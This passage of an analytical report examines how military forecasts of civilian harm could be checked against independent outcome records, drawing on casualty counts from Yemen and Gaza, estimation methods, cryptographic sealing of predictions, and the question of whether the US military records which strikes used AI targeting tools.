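The ministry's count could still be correct, though Amnesty International could not verify the death toll. The 68 dead and 47 injured add up to 115, which would mean that every detainee was killed or hurt. A direct hit on a locked building might have done that, but someone could also have calculated the 47 by subtracting the dead from the number of detainees. Amnesty International's longer briefing, *Yemen*, draws on calls with 15 survivors, 14 of whom had serious injuries. They named 16 of the dead and said the centre had held about 100 to 120 other migrants. Their accounts make the ministry's figures plausible but do not confirm them.

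### Other counts of the same campaign

Three independent groups counted deaths in Operation Rough Rider. Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organisation, published its findings in *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). Middle East Eye (2025) reported Airwars' total for the campaign. Responsible Statecraft compared the Yemen Data Project's count with the official figures.

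| Count | Killed | Injured | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | 153 | 243 | Intelligence, imagery, open sources | Fifteen incidents still undecided |
| Mwatana | 208 | 341 | Visits to several sites, interviews | Attacks its team could not document |
| Airwars | At least 224 | – | Local reports, graded by strength | Many reports repeating one source |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 467 | Record of 339 US strikes | Strikes or deaths that nobody reported |

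Airwars' *The U.S. killed almost as many civilians in 52 days* compares the campaign with the previous 23 years of US action in Yemen, for which Middle East Eye reports at least 258 deaths. Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen* estimates 443 to 642 civilian deaths across all years. That range covers deaths the US has confirmed and those in incidents Airwars grades "Fair", which requires at least two credible sources and likely or confirmed military action nearby. In December 2025 the same page listed only 13 deaths that the US had confirmed, while the three attacks in the 2026 report killed nearly 12 times as many.

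The official total is between 64% and 74% of the independent ones, which makes the official record look more complete than it is, because Airwars and the department nearly agree on two attacks that account for most of the deaths. Airwars recorded at least 83 deaths at the port of Ras Isa and the department recorded 80, while both recorded 68 in Saada. Without those two attacks, Airwars' total for the campaign falls to about 73 deaths and the department's falls to 5. The three attacks in the department's count don't include the 27 April strikes on four homes in the Thaqban area of Sanaa, which reportedly killed at least 11 civilians, eight of them children, though these strikes may be among the 15 cases still under assessment.

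The 15 open cases could reverse the result of a test that counts harmful strikes. Suppose a hypothetical model gave each of the 339 strikes a 2% chance of killing a civilian, and so predicted about 7 harmful strikes. The three confirmed cases give an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.4, which suggests that the model overestimates harm. If civilians also died in all 15 open cases, the ratio would be 2.7, which would suggest that the model greatly underestimates it.

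The comparison also depends on the unit counted. The US said it had hit more than 1,000 targets by 29 April. If the hypothetical 2% applied to each target instead of each strike, the model would have predicted at least 20 harmful attacks, and 18 would be close to that. Before using any of these records, an evaluator has to find out whether one "incident" means one estimate, one bomb or a night of bombing.

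The independent counts have errors in both directions. Houthi officials banned people from sharing names, photos or information about air strikes, and several people told Amnesty International that they were afraid to speak. This may have kept deaths out of all the counts. Some casualties attributed to US strikes may have had a different cause. Most sources blamed the US for injuries in Sanaa on 5 May, but one blamed a failed Houthi missile. Agreement between the groups is also weaker evidence because they can draw on the same statements. For an attack on 2 May, every source Airwars found quoted the health ministry. Mwatana's interviews and site visits are probably the best check on the official toll. Its figure is the lowest of the three independent counts but is still 36% higher than the official one.

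### Findings that arrive years later

The Department of War's report for 2025 also adds casualties from two operations in 2018. One was a ground operation with air support at Al Baghdadi in Iraq, which killed eight civilians and injured 14. The assessment of that operation did include site visits and witness interviews. The other was an air strike near El Burr in Somalia. US Africa Command had already acknowledged that the strike killed a woman and a child, and has now added a teenage boy. The command reopened the case after civil society organisations sent it information, then re-examined the video with new methods and interviewed more people.

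The public learned of these findings more than eight years after the attacks. El Burr was already counted as a harmful strike, so in a validation study the third death would affect a test of how many people died but not a test of whether anyone died. Al Baghdadi apparently had no confirmed civilian casualties before these findings, so a forecast of no harm would have counted as correct for eight years.

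Insurers' development factors would not correct for this kind of delay, because the El Burr finding depended on someone outside the military collecting and submitting evidence.

### Why attackers miss casualties

The coalition learned of most of the deaths it acknowledged because its own crews or analysts noticed civilians on video. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal, "We see what we see from altitude". In Qaiyara, a strike brought down a staircase on children who had hidden beneath it, killing two. An overhead camera could have shown the damage to the back of the house, but not the children under the stairs. Their deaths were also missing from every public database, so monitors who relied on news reports would have missed them too.

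When outsiders report a death, the coalition first tries to match it to a strike in its log. Khan and Gopal found that it rejected the vast majority of outside allegations, usually because it had no record of a strike nearby or because the report was too vague about time and place. This check is reliable only if the log is complete. An Air Force captain told them that the military had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed. Yet the nearest logged strikes were 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant and 150 metres from its main bridge, while the coalition's own videos showed direct hits on both. A spokesman explained that aircraft had struck several targets around the bridge within an hour and the log included only one of them.

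The coalition also dismissed allegations about strikes that left plenty of evidence. Khan and Gopal established that the April 2015 bombing of an electrical substation in Aden killed at least 18 civilians. Airwars had submitted the case to the coalition, which found "insufficient evidence" of harm even though online videos showed wounded children. The New York Times later analysed the Pentagon's assessment files from the war against ISIS and found that the Pentagon had "summarily discounted" many allegations. The military counted 1,417 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. The newspaper visited a sample of strike sites there and in Afghanistan and found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted.

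Official tallies can omit civilian deaths even after the military has judged the reports of them credible. In September 2015 a strike on two houses in Mosul killed four relatives of Basim Razzo, an Iraqi account manager. The coalition posted a video of the strike and described the target as a car-bomb factory. Within six weeks an internal assessment had judged the report of civilian deaths credible, but the coalition left them out of its public tally for more than a year. A spokesman called this "an administrative oversight". During that time, an evaluator who used only the public tally would have recorded no civilian deaths from the strike.

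Pentagon policy since 2023 deals with some of these failures. The people who assess a strike must not have taken part in it, and they must consider information from outside the military. They should find that harm occurred if there is reason to believe it did and no stronger reason to believe it didn't. But they may still recommend taking an allegation no further if they can't match it to a US operation, so a death could go uncounted if the operation that caused it is missing from the log.

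Definitions also explain some of the difference. The Pentagon counts only "civilians who are protected as such" and excludes those who have lost that protection by engaging in hostilities. In 2025 US forces began attacking boats around the Caribbean in operations against what the Pentagon calls "narco-terrorists". The Pentagon reports no civilian casualties from these attacks, while a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft counts more than 100 civilian deaths, using the military's own figure for the number of people killed. Both sides accept that figure but disagree about whether the dead were civilians, so better cameras would not close the gap.

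Military commanders reply that outsiders' counts are unreliable. In 2017 Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had led the coalition, wrote that its critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. The Department of War also points out that it has intelligence and planning data that other organisations lack. These are fair objections to any count that rests on a few social-media posts. When Townsend wrote, Airwars estimated that coalition strikes had killed up to 3,000 Iraqi civilians, about six times the coalition's figure. Its director thought even this might be too low because local reporting in Iraq was weak. The case of the Qaiyara children fits his explanation better than Townsend's, because no database had recorded them.

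### Gaza's death toll and the Israeli database

The main count of deaths in Gaza comes from the side under attack. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded about 53,000 deaths in the war by May 2025. Local Call, an Israeli news site, has reported that even the Israeli military considers the ministry's tolls reliable, but the ministry does not separate civilians from fighters.

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, estimated the civilian share with the help of the attacker's own files. Israeli military intelligence keeps a database of 47,653 people it considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 altogether. If everyone else in the ministry's toll was a civilian, the civilian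 share was

(53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 ≈ 83%

Counting only the certain deaths as fighters raises it to 86%.

The true civilian share could be lower than 83%, despite the "at least" in the title. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the true number of dead fighters was probably higher, because the database leaves out fighters whom nobody could identify by name and those who belonged to neither group. Each additional fighter among the deaths in the ministry's toll would lower the civilian share, and another 4,350 would bring it down to 75%.

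+972 Magazine argues that the civilian share of deaths could be higher than 83%, because studies suggest the ministry has missed many deaths, possibly tens of thousands. The effect on the share depends on who the missing people were. Another 10,000 deaths would raise it to 86% if all were civilians, or lower it to 70% if all were fighters.

Israeli officials have given much higher figures for dead fighters. The army said 17,000 in August 2024 and 14,000 two months later, and its outgoing chief of staff said 20,000 in January 2025. Even 20,000 fighters among 53,000 dead would mean 62% were civilians, compared with the 50% implied by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's claim of one civilian per fighter. Intelligence sources attributed some of the high figures to an older database without names, and an official security source said the early estimates relied largely on commanders' reports.

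Those reports could be badly wrong. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as "terrorists", but an officer in the battalion said that all except two had been unarmed. An unarmed person can still belong to an armed group, so this does not prove that the others were civilians, but it does show that a commander's label is weak evidence of who was killed. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former army complaints ombudsman, said that officers lied about the number killed because the army treated killing more people as success.

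The army confirmed that the newer database exists but gave two different answers about the figures. Its first statement described how it counted dead fighters and did not dispute the numbers. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said the figures were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but did not explain why. The journalists had obtained the totals without names or supporting intelligence, so they could not check individual entries.

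Two other sources offer some support. Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials told the Palestinian analyst Muhammad Shehada that Israel had killed about 6,500 of their members, including political members, by December 2024, though they had reasons to understate their losses. Data from ACLED, an independent conflict monitor, indicate that civilians made up about 94% of the people the Israeli military killed in Gaza after its renewed offensive began in March 2025 (The Guardian, *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel*, 2025), but this figure covers only part of the war. Together the sources make a large civilian majority very likely, but the exact share remains uncertain.

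Even an exact civilian share of deaths would not be enough to test the IDF's collateral-damage estimates. The 83% figure implies about five civilian deaths for each fighter killed. +972 Magazine had earlier reported that the IDF authorised up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior fighter, but that was a limit, not a forecast, so comparing it with the average of five would not show whether the estimates were accurate. The ministry and database totals also don't link deaths to particular strikes, so an evaluator could not match them with the estimates.

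## Building an independent record of outcomes

To match estimates with outcomes, an evaluator needs an independent outcome record, a strike-by-strike account of harm compiled from sources that the reporting party does not control. Building one takes weeks of clerical work for each district, and most of the possible mistakes are clerical.

### From a list of strikes to a list of outcomes

The record starts with the attacker's log of all weapons released. Recorders should add any other strike they learn of from craters, satellite images or residents, because a log can be incomplete, as the coalition's was for Qaiyara.

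Recorders collect every account of harm and save a copy of the original, along with its date and, if they can find out, the source of the author's information. Ten news reports that quote the same ministry statement count as one source.

Matching a report to a strike depends on place and time. Suppose a town of 10 square kilometres suffers 20 strikes in a week, and a resident reports a death there without giving the day. A circle with a radius of 600 metres around the address covers 1.13 square kilometres and would contain, on average, more than two unrelated strikes. A 50-metre radius would include an unrelated strike less than 2% of the time, but it would miss the right one if the resident named the wrong street. Recorders can keep the wider circle and ask for the hour of the attack, which often rules out the other strikes.

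They also have to remove duplicates. Take an invented strike on a house, with these four accounts:

| Source | Account |
|---|---|
| Social-media post | Names a father and two children |
| Hospital log | Three unnamed bodies that night |
| Ministry statement | Five dead in the district |
| Neighbour | Six dead in the house, including a lodger |

Adding up the reported deaths gives 17, but the hospital's three bodies are probably the father and children, and two of the ministry's five died in another street. Three deaths are well supported, and the other three reported by the neighbour need more investigation. The recorder would enter a minimum of three and a maximum of six.

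The record should have separate fields for who carried out the attack and whether each victim was a civilian, and both should allow "unknown" as an answer. If nobody can tell whether a victim was a fighter, the recorder should not infer it from the victim's age and sex.

Recorders grade their confidence in each finding without seeing the forecast, using rules they wrote beforehand. The evaluator can then run the calibration test on the strongest cases alone, then again with the weaker ones included. In the invented house strike, the doubt about the lodger affects a forecast of the number of deaths, but not a forecast of whether any civilian would die.

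Finally, the record must keep "no harm found" separate from "not examined". The coalition did not do this when it calculated its figure of 0.6% for Iraq, and counted every uninvestigated strike as harmless.

### What each source can establish

No single kind of evidence fills all these fields:

| Source | What it can establish | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty recorders working from public reports | Names, places and dates for many incidents | Missing deaths that nobody reported; treating copies as separate reports |
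| Hospital and burial records | That a particular person died, often with the date and injury | Missing bodies under rubble and home burials; omitting the place of the attack |
| Household surveys | Total deaths in a population, including unreported ones | Missing families with no survivors; counting a death twice when a family has split up |
| Satellite imagery | Whether a building collapsed, and between which dates | Missing people killed in the open and damage beneath an intact roof |
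| Video | The time and place of an attack, and sometimes the weapon or the victims | Showing one angle for a short time; carrying a false date or location |
| Witness interviews | Who was inside, who they were and what happened | Faulty memory, fear of the authorities, loyalty to one side |

Two sources are most useful together when they fail for different reasons, so a second video from the same rooftop adds little to the first. A morgue record can confirm a death that a frightened witness would not discuss, and a witness can say which house the body came from.

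### Damage seen from satellites

Satellite imagery is attractive where investigators cannot go because software can search it for collapsed buildings across a whole city. But destroyed buildings are rare even in a heavily bombed city, which makes false alarms a serious problem. In *Monitoring War Destruction from Space*, Mueller, Hersh and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to find destruction in Aleppo by comparing later images with one from 2011, before the fighting reached the city. They divided the populated area into more than 95,000 small squares. In September 2016, only 2.8% of them contained a building that United Nations analysts had classed as destroyed.

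The paper illustrates the difficulty with 100,000 images, of which 100 show destruction. A classifier that detects 90% of the destroyed sites and wrongly flags 15% of the others would produce 90 correct alarms and 14,985 false ones, so only 0.6% of its alarms would be right. On a test set with equal numbers of destroyed and intact sites, 86% of the same classifier's alarms would be right, and a developer could truthfully publish that figure. At Aleppo's destruction rate of 2.8%, about 15% would be right. Newer classifiers may have far lower error rates, but the share of correct alarms will still depend on how common destruction is in the area they search.

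A log of strikes helps here. If half the logged aim points have a destroyed building beside them, a search limited to those points is close to the balanced test, so most alarms will be correct. The search will miss any strike not in the log, so recorders still need to scan more widely to some extent.

The labels used to train such software have their own errors. The UN analysts identified destruction from satellite images, and nobody had checked their labels on the ground. They also left out zones with non-civilian buildings, which an attacker might well strike. Mueller and colleagues trained only on the "destroyed" class, because moderate and severe damage did not show up consistently in the images. They had 23 images of Aleppo over about six years, so several strikes on one block could easily fall between two consecutive images. More frequent images would make it easier to tell the strikes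 apart.

Even perfect damage detection would not produce a death count. A strike can flatten an empty block of flats, and fragments can kill people in a market without damaging a roof. To estimate deaths from damage, an evaluator has to know how many people were present. Taking that number from the attacker's occupancy estimate would be circular, because a planner's error would then appear in both the forecast and the supposed outcome. Imagery is better used to confirm where and when a strike happened and to choose sites for closer investigation.

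### Following up a random sample

In the invented case of 1,000 strikes, the model predicted 40 harmful ones and the attacker reported exactly 40. The remaining 960 appear in its records as harmless, whether or not anyone looked. Investigators draw 96 of the 960 at random, search each site, interview people who lived nearby, and find that 16 of the strikes killed civilians. The calculation is short:

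missed harmful strikes = 960 × 16/96 = 160

Adding the 40 harmful strikes the attacker reported brings the total to 200. The attacker's detection rate was therefore 20% (40 ÷ 200), and the observed-to-expected ratio is 5 (200 ÷ 40).

With only 96 visits, the estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the share of missed harmful strikes, by the Wilson method for proportions, runs from 10.5% to 25.4%. In the invented case:

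| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harmful strikes | 160 | About 100 to 245 |
| All harmful strikes | 200 | About 140 to 285 |
| Attacker's detection rate | 20% | 14% to 29% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 5 | 3.5 to 7.1 |

The model fails the test anywhere in that range. Showing that a model passes is harder. If investigators had found no harmful strikes among the 96, the attacker could still have missed about 30 among the 960, and the ratio could be as high as 1.7.

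These figures also assume that the attacker's 40 reports are right and that the investigators detect every harmful strike at the sites they visit. If they detect only 80%, because residents have cleared the rubble or survivors have moved away, then the 16 harmful strikes they found imply an actual total of 20, and the estimate of missed strikes rises from 160 to 200.

A random sample tests the total, but the evaluator also wants to know whether low forecasts were wrong more often than high ones. Suppose 800 of the 960 hypothetical strikes had low forecasts and 160 had high ones. Investigators visit 40 strike sites from each group and find that 5 strikes in the low group and 15 in the high group caused harm. Each visited site represents 20 strikes in the low group and 4 in the high group, so the estimated number of harmful strikes missed is 100 in the low group and 60 in the high group. This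 design takes 80 visits instead of 96 and gives a separate estimate for each group.

Some sites will be behind a front line or full of unexploded bombs. Suppose investigators can reach only 72 of the 96 and find 12 harmful strikes, the same rate as before:

| What happened at the 24 unreached sites | All harmful strikes | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None of the strikes killed a civilian | 160 | 4 |
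| They were harmful as often as the others | 200 | 5 |
| All of them killed civilians | 400 | 10 |

Chance variation widens this range further. Replacing the 24 sites with nearby ones that are easier to reach would make the sample look complete, but it would leave out the places where the attacker was probably least able to count the dead.

Telephone interviews with displaced neighbours are a better way to fill the gap. If they settled 16 of the 24 cases and 4 of those proved harmful, investigators would know of 16 harmful strikes in total, with 8 sites unresolved. The ratio would then lie between 5 and 7, before allowing for chance.

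### Estimating deaths that no list contains

Where random follow-up is impossible, two incomplete lists can help estimate how much both have missed. The method is called capture–recapture, after its use in counting wild animals. Suppose one list names 60 people killed in a district, another names 50, and 30 people appear on both. The first list contains 30 of the 50 people on the second, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all the dead, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100. In general:

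estimated total = names on first list × names on second list ÷ names on both

The two lists contain 80 different people, so about 20 are missing from both. The 95% interval for the total is about 84 to 115, if the method's assumptions hold.

Each assumption can fail in a way that moves the estimate:

| Assumption | Example of failure | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other | Both recorders read the same social-media pages | Too low |
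| | Families skip one list because the death is already on the other | Too high |
| Recorders can tell when two entries are the same person | Different spellings hide 5 of the 30 matches | 120 instead of 100 |
| Every entry is a real death from the period and cause in question | One list includes people who died of natural causes | Usually too high |
| Everyone had a similar chance of being listed | City deaths get recorded and village deaths don't | Usually too low |

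If some deaths are more likely than others to be listed, the estimate can be far too low. For example, 100 people might die in a city and 100 in a group of villages. In the city, the two lists contain 60 and 50 of the dead, with 30 on both. In the villages, each list contains 10, with one person on both. Multiplying the list totals and dividing by the overlap gives 100 deaths for each place. Pooling the data first gives 70 × 60 ÷ 31, or about 135, when the true number is 200. An evaluator can avoid this by dividing the data by area, but the village estimate then depends on a single name appearing on both lists.

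With a third list, a model can allow for some dependence between pairs of lists. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used three lists for part of its period, and two of the compilers had consulted social media. The study included models that allowed the lists to be related. It also warned that none of the lists might have covered smaller towns and outlying regions adequately, and modelling cannot recover people who had no chance of appearing on any list.

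The same arithmetic works for testing strike forecasts, with harmful strikes in place of names. If two monitoring groups in the invented case identified 120 and 100 harmful strikes, with 60 in common, the estimate would be 200. But monitors often rely on the same local statements, as they did in Yemen. That would inflate the overlap and make the estimate too low.

### Two estimates of deaths in Gaza

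Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues applied capture–recapture to deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. UN Women's *Invisible No More* (2025) describes the three lists they used: Health Ministry morgue records, deaths relatives reported in an online ministry survey, and obituaries on public social-media pages. The ministry asked relatives for each person's name, age, national identity number and place of death, according to the NZ Herald, and the researchers compiled the obituaries by hand. They found relatively little overlap among the lists, which implied that many deaths were on none of them.

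The analysis estimated 64,260 deaths, while the ministry had counted 37,877, Middle East Eye reported. By that estimate, the ministry had missed about 41% of the deaths. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) noted that the analysis excluded deaths from disease, hunger and the loss of medical care.

The single figure suggests more precision than the method supports. The NZ Herald reported that the statistician Patrick Ball thought a range of 47,457 to 88,332 would have been more apt. The ministry recorded 80% of the deaths if the low end is correct, but only 43% if the high end is. Even the low end is 25% above the ministry's count, so Ball's objection casts much more doubt on how many deaths are missing than on whether any are.

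The Algemeiner's *Biased Science* (2025) raised a more basic objection, that the study relies on figures from a ministry under Hamas. Two of the three lists did come from the ministry. Invented names would raise the estimate, because they would lengthen a list without adding matches. The German broadcaster DW reported that the comparison had found many names missing from the ministry's records and no extra names added to them. However, obituaries are better at revealing omissions than fabrications, because many real victims have no obituary. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger reassurance, citing several studies that found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

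Dependence between the lists could have biased the estimate in either direction. A family whose relative died in hospital might have seen no need to fill in the online form, which would make the estimate too high. A family with a working phone might have both filled in the form and posted an obituary, which would make it too low.

A later household survey did not use the ministry's records. Michael Spagat of Royal Holloway, University of London, led the study, and the Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research did the fieldwork. Interviewers visited 2,000 households over seven days from December 2024 and asked about members who had died, according to Cyprus Mail's *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported* (2026). The survey estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025. The ministry's count at that date was 49,090, which is 35% lower.

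If Gaza had about 400,000 households, the survey reached one in 200, and its estimate of 75,200 deaths would correspond to about 376 deaths in the sample. If those deaths were independent, chance alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 68,000 to 83,000. The real uncertainty is larger, because one bomb can kill several members of a household and many of their neighbours.

The main criticism concerns the sample. AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* summarises a 2026 reanalysis of the survey's data by the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin. They found that one team of interviewers had recorded about a quarter of all the violent deaths while visiting only a small fraction of the households. Location data indicated that sampling areas overlapped and that interviewers had covered only small parts of them.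 Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* highlights their warning that relatives living apart might have reported the same death twice.

The survey team has offered an explanation involving shelters, quoted in a critical article in The Jewish Chronicle. It is plausible, since people from the worst-bombed districts may have ended up in the same shelters. If so, a large part of the estimate depends on a few places, and sampling different shelters could have changed it considerably. Spagat (2025) called an earlier critique by DellaPergola "error-laden and internally contradictory", but that reply came a year before the reanalysis and so does not address it.

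The criticism seems to weaken the estimate of 75,200 deaths more than the finding that the ministry undercounted. Removing every death recorded by the unusual team would leave about 56,000, still above the ministry's 49,090. The survey would match the official count only if about 35% of its estimated deaths were duplicates or other excess. That is possible if the whole sample was unrepresentative, but the survey also misses families with no survivors, because nobody is left to interview.

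The two studies used different evidence and both concluded that the ministry had missed somewhere between a third and two-fifths of violent deaths. Middle East Eye also reports an estimate of 78,318 from the Max Planck researchers, Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues, but this is not a third independent confirmation. Their model uses the relation

true deaths = reported deaths ÷ reporting rate

and takes its information about the reporting rate from earlier work, including the capture–recapture study. The UN had recorded 45,541 deaths in Gaza by the end of 2024, and dividing that by 59% gives about 77,000. What the model adds is a better treatment of uncertainty. It uses a range of plausible reporting rates, which can differ by age and sex, and carries that range through to the final result.

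### Connecting deaths to strikes

Even an exact death toll for Gaza would not show whether the forecasts for individual strikes were accurate. Suppose that 1,000 strikes killed 500 civilians. One model predicted 0.5 deaths for every strike, and another predicted 5 deaths for each of 100 strikes and none for the other 900. Both predicted the right total. If all 500 deaths occurred in the 900 strikes for which the second model predicted none, its forecasts for individual strikes were badly wrong, but its total would still match the death toll.

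An evaluator cannot correct each strike's reported toll by dividing it by the campaign's reporting rate, because the share of deaths reported may differ between strikes. At a rate of 65%, two reported deaths would become about three, even if the strike killed only two people. A strike with no reported deaths would stay at zero, even if it killed an entire family whose bodies were still under the rubble. The campaign total also includes people killed by artillery and gunfire, and in Gaza the ministry's count includes fighters.

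An independent estimate of total deaths can still expose a very large error if the attacker discloses its forecasts. If the forecasts added up to 10,000 civilian deaths from air strikes and independent evidence indicated 30,000 or more, the forecasts would be too low on average, but the evaluator would not know which ones to correct.

Recorders need to link each victim to a place and a time. Gaza's published lists of identified dead include identity numbers, names, ages and sex (Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues). The ministry's more detailed reports grouped deaths into men, women, children and the elderly, and sometimes by hospital, according to The Washington Institute. None of these details identifies a strike. The ministry's online form includes the place of death, which is more useful, and household interviewers could ask for both the place and the date. Every Casualty Counts, an organisation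 concerned with recording individual deaths, quotes the survey's conclusion that such research is feasible even in very difficult conflicts.

Airwars has compared names from open sources with the official Palestinian lists. When a name in an incident file matches one on an official list, the recorder can link an identity number to a particular attack. The evaluator then needs the attacker's coordinates and time of impact to link the attack to its forecast.

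Governments have already promised some of the data. By October 2025, 88 states had endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis explain in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* that the declaration commits states to collect and share data on civilian harm and to facilitate similar work by the UN, the Red Cross and civil society. They say the data should ideally be broken down by age, gender and disability. To validate estimates, states would also have to release a strike number, or at least a time and place precise enough to match the harm to an estimate.

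Recorders will be unable to match some deaths to strikes, most often deaths in small or remote incidents with few witnesses. If they linked deaths to only 150 of the 200 harmful strikes in the invented case, a test that treated every other strike as harmless would give a ratio of 3.75 instead of 5.

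## Sealing predictions and inspecting at random

Even a complete record of outcomes can't expose bad forecasts if the force can change them afterwards. Once it learns which strikes killed civilians, it could raise its estimates for those strikes, delete the files, or say that it never used the model for them. Cryptography makes altered estimates easy and inexpensive to detect. Finding deleted files is harder, because someone has to count weapons and visit sites.

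### How a sealed prediction works

A sealed prediction relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the strike, the force puts the strike number, the forecast, the inputs, the model version, the planned attack and a long random number into one file.
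2. It hashes the file and sends the hash to an outside body, which notes the time of arrival.
3. After the strike, once secrecy allows, it hands over the file.
4. The outside body hashes the file itself and compares the result with the hash it already holds.

If anyone has changed the forecast from 1% to 10% in the meantime, the hashes won't match.

The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the contents. A forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so someone who knew the rest of the file could hash all 101 versions and see which one matched. Adding a 256-bit random number creates far too many possible versions to try.

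*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, describes a scheme of this kind for North Korea's nuclear sites. The scheme adds a second random number, which the outside party supplies, to show that the file is no older than that number. For strikes, the outside body could issue a new number every hour, so that a planner could not pass off last month's forecast as one made that morning.

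The file can identify the model by a hash of the model's software, so auditors can later check that they are rerunning the same version. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests hashing military software for inspectors, but says the technical viability of such methods needs more research.

A force could cheat if it found two files with the same hash, one forecasting 1% and the other 40%, because it could then reveal whichever suited the outcome. Researchers have produced two documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older hash function. Philippe and colleagues estimate that finding such a pair for a secure 256-bit function would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. They also suggest combining several functions, so that the seal holds as long as one of them is secure.

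The seal shows that the file existed when the hash arrived and has not changed since, but not that its contents are accurate. If a planner entered 4 occupants for a building that held 12, the seal would preserve the 4. This is still useful to an auditor, because nobody can later replace the 4 with a better-looking number without detection.

A seal also doesn't prove that the force made only one forecast. The force could seal forecasts of 1%, 20% and 60% for the same strike and later open only the best one. The outside body can prevent this by giving each strike one serial number and requiring the force to open every file submitted under that number.

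### Finding strikes that nobody logged

Deleting a record leaves a gap in the serial numbers. Philippe and colleagues also describe putting the hash of each declaration into the next one, so that removing an entry from the middle would break the chain. Neither method detects a strike that nobody entered.

One way to find such strikes is to account for the weapons:

weapons used in combat = opening stock + deliveries − training use, transfers and losses − closing stock

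Suppose a force starts the year with 3,000 guided bombs, receives 500, uses or loses 150 outside combat, and has 1,950 left. It must have dropped 1,400 in combat. If its strike log lists only 1,340, then 60 bombs are unaccounted for. The calculation doesn't show where they fell, and a dishonest force could record combat bombs as training losses. The method is also of little use for cannon shells, because forces fire so many of them.

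The weapon system can also record each strike. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed this for a treaty banning weapons that choose their own targets. The operator's console would contain a "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, which would store a time stamp and a hash of the data around each order to fire. A second glass box on the armed drone would detect the launch. Inspectors would periodically download the contents of both. They meant the scheme to check that a person had ordered each attack, but a launch with no matching order would also reveal a missing strike file. The scheme covers remotely operated weapons, so it would have to be extended to include crewed aircraft.

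Casualty recorders may also find strikes missing from the log. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) describes recovering flight logs, images and video from drone wreckage, but warns that advanced military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data.

The log could be tested against outsiders' reports by adapting the North Korean scheme. Philippe and colleagues divide the country into a grid of 151,200 points, each a little under two kilometres from the next. They expect only 100 to 200 points to have a site to declare, but the state would seal an entry for every point, including the empty ones. It could then open one entry without revealing any other.

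An attacker could seal a similar grid every night, with each square marked "strike" or "no strike". If a resident reported an explosion, the outside body would ask to see that square for that date. A "no strike" entry would be hard to defend if investigators had found fragments of the attacker's bomb there. The attacker would also have to decide which strikes to hide before it knew which had witnesses.

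### Whether the US military knows which strikes used AI

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

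Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had contributed to the error. A Central Command spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

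That second statement concerns one strike, but some accounts apply it more broadly. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, applies it to AI-enabled strikes in Iraq generally. Airwars also presents it as a general inability to tell which strikes used AI, although the words it quotes are narrower.

The two replies can both be true if the investigators never looked for AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says none examined the technology used in choosing the target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, does put a standard label on AI-generated intelligence products, but it isn't clear whether that label ever reaches the file on a strike.

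In an earlier case, the information took years to come out. During the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a helicopter attack killed two farm workers and maimed a third. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from a book by Katrina Manson. The military had rejected the survivor's claim. A validation study that relied on official information in 2020 would therefore have counted the strike as neither AI-assisted nor harmful.

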